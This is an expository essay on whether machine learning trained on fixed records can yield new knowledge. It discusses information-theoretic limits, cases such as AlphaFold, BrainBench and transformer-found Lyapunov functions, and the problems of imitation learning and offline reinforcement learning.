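Increasing training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations lowers the loss only from about 1.84 to 1.80. On this view, models trained with less compute eventually come close to models trained with much more.

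However, this argument is that models converge on each other, and they could do so well above human ability. A finite set of abilities can include many that no person has. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that a tiny difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. For example, only a small share of tokens involve arithmetic, but predicting them requires its rules. They also limit their claim to a fixed body of human text, and think AI can far exceed people with reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

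The 1.7 is also hard to interpret. It is the loss the curve predicts would remain after unlimited training, but a curve fitted to models that are feasible to train can't distinguish truly random text from text that would take an infeasible amount of computing to predict.

### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) make a more basic objection in *Climbing towards NLU*, arguing that a system trained only to predict strings can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. Training on strings gives the system only one side of this relation, the form.

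Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander describes her new coconut catapult, it passes as human by replying "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what the words refer to. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

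Current chatbots handle such requests much better, but many were also trained on images and human feedback, so their success doesn't directly refute a claim about systems trained on form alone. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) disputes the claim, arguing that people use language to store experience and knowledge, so learning from language is learning about the world. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) says the answer depends on what "meaning" covers. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it names, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. A language model might capture sense without access to the planet.

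Neural networks represent words and images as lists of numbers called embeddings. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can map word embeddings from language models onto embeddings from vision models well enough to retrieve the right visual concepts. Text therefore seems to preserve some of the structure of the things it describes, even for a model that has never seen them.

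The objection is weaker for mathematics, because a model can learn from the symbols that 83 is a factor of 8051 without seeing 83 objects. It is stronger when writers leave information out. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that when someone describes a numerical record in words, no amount of training can restore the lost detail. If a nurse writes only that a patient's blood pressure was "high", a model can estimate the reading but can't recover the exact number.

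### What processing cannot add

This argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data collected about it, and Y anything computed from X alone, perhaps with some added randomness. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing data can't increase what it tells you about the world.

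For example, someone rolls a die and writes down only "odd" or "even". The roll carries about 2.58 bits of information, and the note records one of them. No model, however large, can guess the number from the note more than a third of the time. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the same inequality to limit how informative any model's answers can be, given its input. Similarly, a model can't infer the results of experiments that nobody ran unless something in the record bears on them.

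But the ceiling is higher than it sounds, because it depends on everything in the corpus, including connections between documents that no one person has read. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues for a stricter limit, with a model's knowledge "strictly confined" within a boundary defined by its training data. If that boundary contains only recorded pairs of inputs and outputs, a model that has learned to multiply would not count as knowing any product missing from the corpus, a restriction the data-processing inequality doesn't imply.

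It does not limit deduction either. A theorem follows from its axioms, so by Shannon's measure, the standard measure of information, someone who knows the axioms has no uncertainty about the theorem. A proof adds no information, just as the factors 83 and 97 add none to 8051. But proofs can take centuries to find. A computer could list every possible proof in order of length and would eventually reach a proof of any provable theorem, but the search could outlast the universe. Shannon's measure does not include search time because it is defined for someone with unlimited computing power.

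Zenil and colleagues doubt that language models can improve themselves by training on their own output, but they accept this distinction. They argue that the inequality sets an upper limit, while the choice of representation and search procedure determines how much of the available information a learner with finite resources can use. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes knowledge that is implicit in what a system already has but requires computation to reach.

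### Information for a learner with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes this cost into account. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. Add the program's length in bits, |P|, to the average number of bits it takes to record the data using those probabilities, and choose the program with the smallest total:

P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }.

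The length of this best program, |P*|, is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure a learner with this time limit can extract. The other term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random to that learner.

A pseudorandom generator, for example, might turn a random 256-bit seed into a million bits that no practical test can distinguish from coin flips. The output contains at most 256 bits of information by Shannon's measure, but for a learner with realistic computing power, it has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. So computation can create information in this sense, but the information may be useless noise.

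To find out when it creates structure instead, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps under three rules that are about equally simple to write down. The models quickly learned everything they could about rule 15 but made no progress on rule 30. With rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly as they learned more structure.

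Another experiment resembles the murder mystery. A program picked a random row of 32 cells, applied rule 30 four times, and hid some of the starting cells. The model had to predict the final row from the remaining cells. It reached the lowest possible loss, apparently by trying every combination of values for the hidden cells and ruling out those that didn't fit. The program that made the data only ran the rule forwards and never had to do this. But the computing power the model needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

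In an easier version, the program generated sequences of eight symbols using a table of probabilities, and the model saw only part of the table. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far, which the program didn't need to do because it had the whole table.

These experiments refute the general claim that a model can't learn a method absent from the process that produced its data. They are weaker evidence about human text, because every training example rewarded the same inference, while a corpus rewards many inferences only rarely. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any given new task. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that epiplexity measures the structure available in principle, not what it takes to acquire it in a real training run. Epiplexity is also difficult to estimate. The simplest method,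 which uses the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss, gives only a rough estimate. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that existing methods don't provide an easily computed signal to train on directly.

Extra structure can also substitute for computing power. In another test with rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly seemed to learn how moving patterns travel and collide. Above a certain computing budget, a model that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, probably by just applying the rule repeatedly. The measured epiplexity then dropped sharply.

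The order of the data also matters, as it did in the factor list. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on Lichess games with the moves written before the final position, and others with the final position first. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and the models trained to do this had higher loss but also higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, they were no better than the other models at chess puzzles, but they were significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

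## Has supervised learning alone produced new knowledge?

The experiments with cellular automata used artificial data, so they don't show whether training on a fixed record of real data has ever produced new knowledge. Several cases from science suggest that it has, without any reinforcement learning. They differ in where the right answers came from and in how well anyone checked that the results were new.

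### Connecting findings that nobody had connected

The idea is older than the networks. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes blood vessels in the fingers spasm and cut off blood flow. He had no patients or data of his own. *EpiphaNet* recounts that a few articles reported thicker blood and stiffer red blood cells than usual in Raynaud's patients, while articles that never mentioned Raynaud's reported that fish oil had the opposite effects. Swanson compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on the blood changes that might help in Raynaud's, and found no citations or other bibliographic clues linking the two groups.

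Swanson (1989) wrote in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* that nobody had proposed the fish oil hypothesis for Raynaud's before, and that a trial with 32 patients now supported it. In that trial, the median time before cold set off an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes in six weeks among patients who took fish oil. However, the full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), concluded that fish oil helps only in primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, and not when another disease causes it.

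Swanson combined known facts, as in the two-step questions about Glimmerhold, but nobody told him which facts to combine. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked topics by how many intermediate terms they shared with Raynaud's, and fish oil ranked 1,025th. The literature implied the link between them, but it also implied many others, and Swanson picked this one by reading titles himself.

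Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, automated the choice of materials. They trained a small network on about 3.3 million scientific abstracts to predict which words appear near each word. Training gave every word a list of 200 numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar neighbours got similar embeddings. The researchers added no labels or chemical knowledge. They then ranked materials by how close their embeddings were to that of "thermoelectric", the term for materials that turn differences in temperature into electricity.

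Some materials ranked high even though they had never appeared in an abstract with the word "thermoelectric". For example, the numbers for CsAgGa₂Se₄ linked it to "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "photovoltaic applications", and many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides with a band gap.

To test such picks, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained 18 more versions, each only on abstracts from before a cutoff year between 2001 and 2018. A version's top 50 picks were on average eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. The top five picks from abstracts published before 2009 included CuGaTe₂, which researchers first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and which is now one of the best. Researchers later suggested two of the other four as good thermoelectrics. Nobody had yet studied the last two, which contain expensive or toxic elements.

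The eightfold figure measures what researchers chose to study, so a model could score well by predicting research trends. Much of the advantage also comes from picking materials with a band gap, which most thermoelectrics need. Compared with random materials that have one, the picks were only three times as likely to be studied. Physics calculations that were not used in training provide better evidence. Among 7,663 compounds that had never appeared alongside thermoelectric terms, the top ten picks had an average calculated power factor (one component of thermoelectric performance) of 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all the candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics.

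More recently, Radaković, Batalović and Novaković (2026) warn in *Word embeddings as autonomous predictors in materials design* that embeddings can vary because the text they come from is uneven. Other researchers have moved on to language models that write out whole hypotheses. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) tests its hypotheses against papers published later, and criticises earlier language-model systems for relying on what judges thought at the time, though at least one earlier system, *BioDisco* (2025), had also tried to predict discoveries made after a cutoff date. BioDisco runs on GPT-4.1, a commercial chat model that OpenAI trained further after its initial training to predict text, so its results can't be credited to text prediction alone.

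### Research ideas, before and after someone tries them

The best-known study of model-written research ideas also used a model trained with more than supervised learning. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each, and built an agent to produce ideas on the same topics. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model whose further training included reinforcement learning from feedback. It looked up relevant papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded the duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which came from people and which from the agent.

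The reviewers gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. But the human writers were probably not at their best. Most came up with an idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their ideas in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked at the top and bottom, the groups agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The agent also repeated itself, producing only about 200 distinct ideas in each batch of 4,000.

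In a follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the agent's ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, and reviewers scored the results blind. Here are the average scores out of 10:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
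|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, though with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. A high novelty score for a proposal is therefore weak evidence that it will lead to new knowledge.

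### Predicting the results of experiments

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two competing research ideas would work better. They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers and used the published experiments to determine which one did better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on pairs published after its original training data ended. In natural language processing, the system picked the better idea 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 48.9 per cent for human experts, which is about chance. The system was also right 63.6 per cent of the time on unpublished ideas, some of them written by an AI agent.

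For text prediction without later training, the best evidence comes from a neuroscience test called BrainBench. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and changed the results in each one, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task was to tell the original from the altered version. Luo and colleagues took the version with the lower next-token loss as the language model's choice, rather than asking it for a written answer.

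The models averaged 81.4 per cent, while 171 human experts averaged 63.4 per cent. Answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item averaged 66.2 per cent. Base models did better than versions of the same models tuned for conversation, so the tuning wasn't the source of the ability and may have damaged it.

Several checks suggest that the models had not already seen the abstracts. For instance, the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience, leaving out preprints and the test items, and it still beat the experts.

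A harder objection is that a model might recognise the original abstract because it reads more naturally than the edited one, rather than because its result is more plausible. Luo and colleagues found that the models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the changes, and concluded that the models were relating the results to the methods and background. That is probably part of the explanation, but hiding the rest of the abstract would also hide any awkward fit between the edit and the text around it. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) adds that models trained on text written backwards also excel at BrainBench, so models don't need to read the way people do to succeed at it.

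Later tests in other fields have given mixed results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4, which had also been trained on human feedback, play the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and it was at least as good as human forecasters. *SciPredict* (2026) uses 405 harder tasks from physics, biology and chemistry. Some leading models beat the human experts, but the models were right only about 20 per cent of the time, however confident they were. The experts were right about 5 per cent of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable and 80 per cent on those they considered predictable. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more accurate when they were more confident. Part of the difference may come from how researchers measure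 confidence, since Luo and colleagues read it from the models' probabilities and warn that asking a model in words may be less reliable.

A laboratory can use a good forecast of this kind to choose which experiment to run first, but it still has to run the experiment to get a finding.

### Learning from measurements

AlphaFold comes closer to replacing the experiment. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for half a century to predict the shape from the sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a DeepMind network that learned to do this from structures that laboratories had already determined with X-rays and other techniques. Its training labels are these measured structures, so their accuracy isn't limited by how well people can predict folding.

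The network also gets versions of the same protein from many species. As *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains, these show which amino acids have evolved together. If a change at one position tends to come with a change at another, the two are probably close together in the folded protein. DeepMind also trained AlphaFold on its own most confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had measured, but the system never ran an experiment or got feedback on those predictions.

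Novelty is unusually easy to check in protein structure prediction. In CASP, a competition held regularly since 1994, teams predict protein structures while laboratories are still measuring them. AlphaFold 2 had a summed score of 244.0 in the 2020 round and the second-placed team had 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. The structures had not been published, so they couldn't have been in the training data.

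Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) then applied AlphaFold to nearly all human proteins in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. After decades of work, laboratories had determined structures covering only 17 per cent of the amino acids in those proteins. They have not yet tested most of the predictions for the rest, but AlphaFold's results in the competition give good reason to trust many of them. This is the strongest case so far that supervised learning can produce knowledge nobody had.

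AlphaFold is also a case of interpolation. Laboratories had measured the structures of proteins scattered across an enormous space of possible sequences, and the network learned enough from them to predict many of the structures in between. In *Starting at Go*, Rothman (2023) stresses how much AlphaFold depended on decades of these experiments.

### Working backwards from the answer

Some problems let researchers make their own labels without measuring anything. One of them comes from the study of systems that change over time, such as a swinging pendulum or the planets. A system is stable if, whenever it starts close enough to its resting point, it stays close. In 1892 the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove this without solving the system's equations. Write the system as x′ = f(x), where x′ is the rate of change of x, and put the resting point at 0. The system is stable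 if there is a smooth function V with

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x,

V(x) → ∞ as x moves infinitely far from 0,

∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 for every x other than 0.

V works like height in a bowl with its lowest point at 0. The gradient ∇V points uphill, so the last condition means that the system never moves to a higher level. Take the system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y. One Lyapunov function for it is V = ln(1 + 5x²) + y², which changes at the rate

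−[5x² + 5x²y² + 5(x − xy)² + 2y²] / (1 + 5x²).

Everything in the brackets is a square times a positive number, so V never increases. Checking this takes a few lines of algebra, but there is no general method for finding V. Software such as SOSTOOLS can search for polynomial solutions to small polynomial systems, but this system has no polynomial solution.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a network to find such functions by starting from the answers. Suppose their program picks V = x² + 2y². The gradient is (2x, 4y), so a system that moves in the direction (−2x, −4y) always goes downhill. The program multiplies each part by a random square, here x² and 1, which gives (−2x³, −4y) and still never leads uphill. Then it adds some movement at right angles to the gradient, such as x times (4y, −2x), which leaves V unchanged. The result is

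x′ = −2x³ + 4xy,

y′ = −2x² − 4y.

The network gets only these two equations and must produce x² + 2y². As with 8051 and its factors, building the problem from the answer is much easier than solving it. Without the sideways movement, the network might only have to learn to integrate, which is a simpler task. The program also expands and simplifies the equations to remove traces of how it made them.

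Alfarano and colleagues generated a million polynomial systems and a million non-polynomial ones this way, with two to five equations each. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, from scratch to predict the symbols of V. They used no human solutions, and the labels were correct by construction.

A network trained like this might learn only to undo the program that made its examples. To test for that, the researchers generated random polynomial systems and kept those that a conventional solver could handle. The network trained on backward-made polynomial systems solved 73 per cent of the random ones. Adding 300 solver-made examples of a related, easier problem to the million training examples raised this to 83 per cent.

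The main test used random systems with no known solution. The researchers removed only the most obviously unstable ones, so many of the rest may have no Lyapunov function at all. Here are the shares that each method solved, using the best of several networks and of several earlier neural methods:

| Random test systems | Conventional solver | Earlier neural methods | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
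| Polynomial, 2–3 equations | 1.1% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Polynomial, 2–5 equations | 0.7% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Non-polynomial, 2–3 equations | – | 3.5% | 12.7% |

The transformers had 50 guesses per system and succeeded if a verifier accepted at least one. This involved some search at run time, but the verifier's verdicts played no part in training these networks. In a separate experiment, Alfarano and colleagues trained a network further on 1,000 of its own verified answers, and its scores on the polynomial systems rose from 11.7 to 13.5 per cent and from 9.6 to 11.9 per cent. That extra step counts as interactive learning, but the network already had most of its ability before it.

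Twenty-five first-year master's students in mathematics each had half an hour to solve three problems. They solved 9.3 per cent, while the network solved 84 per cent of problems of the same kind. This is weak evidence about how the network compares with experts, and SOSTOOLS can solve all of these problems.

The logarithm example is also less surprising than it looks. One of the networks produced that function when allowed 100 guesses, but mathematicians had published a similar one in 2011. The program that generated the training examples had ln(1 + x²) among its building blocks, so the network had already been trained on functions of this kind.

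In a later comparison, the transformer solved fewer polynomial systems than SOSTOOLS, a conventional solver. Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, gave each method five minutes per system to find a function that works within a bounded region. On the two sets of polynomial systems, the transformer solved 22 and 19 per cent, while SOSTOOLS solved 43 and 45. The 2024 study had used a Python counterpart of SOSTOOLS, which solved only 23 and 24 per cent in the new tests, so the earlier comparison probably made the conventional approach look weaker than it is. The transformer still solved 30 per cent of the non-polynomial systems, which SOSTOOLS can't handle.

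Many of the transformer's failures came from its coefficients. When Fu and colleagues kept the terms it proposed but computed new coefficients by standard optimisation, its successes rose from 141 to 263 out of 600. In their own system, a small language model proposes only the terms, and optimisation computes the coefficients. The system solved 297 after supervised training on known solutions, and 326 after they added a local search and trained the model on what the search found. Of 109 systems from the control literature, it solved 92 and SOSTOOLS solved 68.

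Using this kind of inversion, the transformer found correct answers to problems that nobody had solved, but the method works only when the problem is easy in reverse. It wouldn't work for finding cures, for example, because nobody can pick a cure and calculate which disease it treats. Interpolation needs many measured examples close to the new case, and recombination needs the separate pieces to have been published. Supervised learning has produced new knowledge in all three ways, most convincingly where a proof or a measurement could confirm the answer. In each case, people had already decided what to look for. For example, Tshitoyan and colleagues chose the word "thermoelectric", and Lyapunov defined his functions 132 years before a network learned to find them.

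## What does a fixed record of human behaviour leave out?

The networks that predicted protein structures and Lyapunov functions gave one answer to each problem. Driving a car or writing a long proof takes many decisions, and each changes the situation for the next. A record of people doing these things covers only the situations they got into and the choices they made there. An AI that imitates them but chooses differently, even once, may end up in a situation the record doesn't cover.

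### Small errors that grow

Suppose a careful driver stays in the middle of the lane for a whole recorded trip. A network trained on the recording steers as the driver did 99 per cent of the time. When it makes a mistake, the car drifts towards the kerb. The recording doesn't show how to steer back to the middle of the lane, because the driver never left it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Say the imitator has a chance ε of choosing differently from the expert in the situations the expert met, a run lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

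J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the last term is 100, which is the cost of failing at every step, so the bound rules nothing out. The real cost depends on the road. Here is the expected cost on two imaginary ones. On the first, the car returns to its lane straight after each error, and on the second, the first error leaves it in a ditch for the rest of the run:

| Steps | Recovers at once (εT) | Never recovers | Upper bound (εT²) |
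|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

Going from 10 to 20 steps doubles the total error on the road without a ditch and nearly quadruples it on the road with one. At 100 steps, the total error is 37 times as high on the road with the ditch, although the imitator copies the driver equally well on both roads.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The imitator drives, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developers add these answers to the data, retrain the network and repeat. The learning is interactive because the imitator's own mistakes determine which situations the expert labels. The extra loss then grows roughly as uεT, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if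 the expert takes over straight afterwards. This value is small if the expert can get back on course within a few steps, but close to T if the action puts the car in a ditch, where the expert's advice can no longer help.

Researchers often treated the quadratic penalty as a basic weakness of offline imitation, but Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that it can disappear. They assume that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, that the network can represent the expert's way of acting, and that it uses the same parameters at every step. Training must also use the logarithmic loss, which is the cross-entropy used for language models. With n demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator then falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

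8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here R is the most reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of ways of acting that the network can represent. T does not appear, but if each step can earn up to one point, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T².

The proof limits the chance of a slip anywhere in the run, because the imitator does exactly what the expert would have done until its first slip. The older argument assumes that the error rate per step stays the same as runs get longer. But longer demonstrations also contain more choices to learn from, and Foster and colleagues show that the limit on the chance of a slip depends on the number of demonstrations, not on their length. If that chance is 1 per cent, a 100-step run beside the ditch has an expected loss of at most 1.

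These assumptions don't fit text very well. Human writers don't always continue a sentence the same way, and when the expert varies like this, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as T², even if the learner can ask the expert more questions. This penalty can also return if the network can't represent the expert exactly. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow significantly with the length of the run. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, and Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex expert.

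### Mistaking effects for causes

Some errors persist no matter how many demonstrations the imitator gets. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which works well on the recordings but fails when the network has to drive. A network trained on images without the dashboard drives better.

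A one-minute recording of driving, at ten frames per second, might contain a single stop in which the driver brakes for three seconds. If the brake light shows what the driver did in the previous frame, the rule "brake when the light is on" is 99.7 per cent accurate. It is wrong in only two of the 600 frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. But a car following this rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on.

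De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving study set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Networks that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings of driving better than networks that didn't, but they drove worse. They covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

To find the true cause, someone has to break the link between the light and the braking. De Haan and colleagues suggest asking the expert what they would do in selected situations, or having several networks drive, each relying on different inputs, and comparing their rewards. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the problem as a persistent hazard for robots that has so far required either a separate fix for each case or expensive questioning of an expert. In the case it analyses, copying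 one of the inputs is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so no amount of data removes the shortcut.

A model can make a related mistake about the words it writes. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, but not told where the prize was, correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize.

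Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it becomes certain that it has won. Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box opened. The model computes

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1,

where the sum is over the two possible values of θ. The correct calculation is

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = ½.

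The notation do(a) means that the model made the choice itself, without knowing θ. Unlike the expert's choice, the model's choice is not evidence about where the prize is, so the model can learn only from what happens when the box opens.

A base model gets its own earlier words as input in the same form as anyone else's. Ortega and colleagues give the example of a fast-food assistant that has no menu but says that cheeseburgers are on it. People who wrote such sentences in the training text had usually read the menu, so the model may continue as though its made-up sentence came from someone who had read it too. Putting the actual menu in the prompt solves the problem, because the model then has the same information as those writers. Ortega and colleagues also show how to train a model to treat its own actions correctly, but their method needs an expert who can respond to what the model does.

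### Joining the good parts of bad attempts

Both problems concern how well an imitator copies. Offline reinforcement learning, which also uses recorded rewards, aims to do better than the record.

Suppose a log contains two trips to the office through the same junction. The first driver reached the junction in 10 minutes but then spent 40 minutes in traffic, for a total of 50. The second took 30 minutes to reach the junction and 15 more to reach the office, for a total of 45. A learner that combines the first driver's route to the junction with the second driver's route from it gets to the office in 25 minutes, even though neither driver made that whole trip.

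Researchers call this stitching. One common method estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s:

Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions available there. If each minute counts as −1, the best value at the junction is −15, so taking the first driver's route to the junction is worth −10 − 15 = −25. The good ending raises the value of a start that never led to it in the log. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives a cooking example, in which a robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers could probably learn to make one with onions and carrots.

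Sequence models are worse at this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, explains that the Decision Transformer, which learns to continue recorded sequences given a target score, may not reliably produce a combination that none of those sequences contains. If every recorded trip took at least 45 minutes, for example, asking it for a 25-minute trip doesn't help much. *DaCe-DT* (2026) reports the same weakness in models trained on many tasks at once.

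The maximum in the formula can also mislead the learner. If the log never shows some action, nothing in the data corrects the network's guess about its value, and the maximum favours guesses that are too high. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with a factory log that shows a job going to one machine with a reward of −3 and to another with −5. The learner concludes that a third machine, which nobody tried, must be best, but it is the worst. The paper's method lowers the estimated value of actions that the log doesn't support. This is safer, but a learner that lowers its estimates for all untried actions will also pass over a third machine that really is best. An interactive learner could send one job there and find out. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this advantage as testing "what-if" hypotheses by acting.

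Where the log does cover the alternatives, the gains can be large. Van Remmerden and colleagues trained networks to schedule factory jobs from logs made by three kinds of simple program. The table shows how much longer the resulting schedules took than the best known ones, on average. The two trained networks made 100 attempts at each problem and kept the best:

| Source of the log | Best program behind the log | Behavioural cloning | Offline reinforcement learning |
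|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 28.2% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Simple dispatching rules | 14.1% | 10.7% | 6.6% |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.7% | 8.3% | 6.4% |

The network that learned from random schedules did better than the genetic algorithm, which had searched for good ones. Random choices covered 7.7 times as many combinations of situation and action as the dispatching rules did. But scheduling suits this approach unusually well, because each step's reward measures exactly how much delay that step added, and even a terrible schedule runs to the end. When the researchers gave each recorded run a 10 per cent chance of stopping at every step, learning from random data went from the best option to the worst. In many other tasks, a random actor fails early, so its record doesn't include the later stages.

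Recent robotics systems also outperform their demonstrators, usually by learning from their own actions as well. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a system that both watches an expert and practises. It relies less on the expert when its own experience looks more promising, which lets it surpass an expert who is not very good.

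Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, studied tasks that people can rarely, if ever, demonstrate to a robot. One was to carry a plate of eight small tomatoes without spilling any, using two remotely controlled grippers. Across three such tasks, operators succeeded in at most one attempt in ten, but they could say what went wrong, for example that the plate tilted too far. A coding agent wrote software that blocked or softened risky commands, and revised it after each round of attempts. The operators then succeeded 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and networks trained on the resulting data succeeded 60 to 70 per cent of the time with the software still running. The robots therefore learned tasks that people could rarely, if ever, demonstrate unaided, but only after several rounds of trial and error had produced the missing data.

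### Learning to experiment from a record

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a system can learn how to experiment from a fixed record. They agree that finding new causes requires acting, but their result counts against the common argument that a system trained on passive data can therefore learn only correlations.

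Researchers built small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the others. Then it received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used the results to choose the best action. The researchers trained a network to copy the expert by behavioural cloning. In all the training episodes, D had no effect on E, even indirectly.

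In the test, D was either the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from that influence to E. The network ran its experiments, discovered the new link and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the largest E so far. In a second test, with ten variables, five of them relevant, the network also experimented on the relevant ones when the combination was new.

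Lampinen and colleagues' network avoided the mistake with the boxes because the expert it copied started out without knowing the answer and followed a routine for finding it, which the network could follow too. The expert who opened the right box already knew the answer, so copying the choice without the knowledge was useless. Records of people investigating something should therefore be safer to imitate than records of people who already know the answer.

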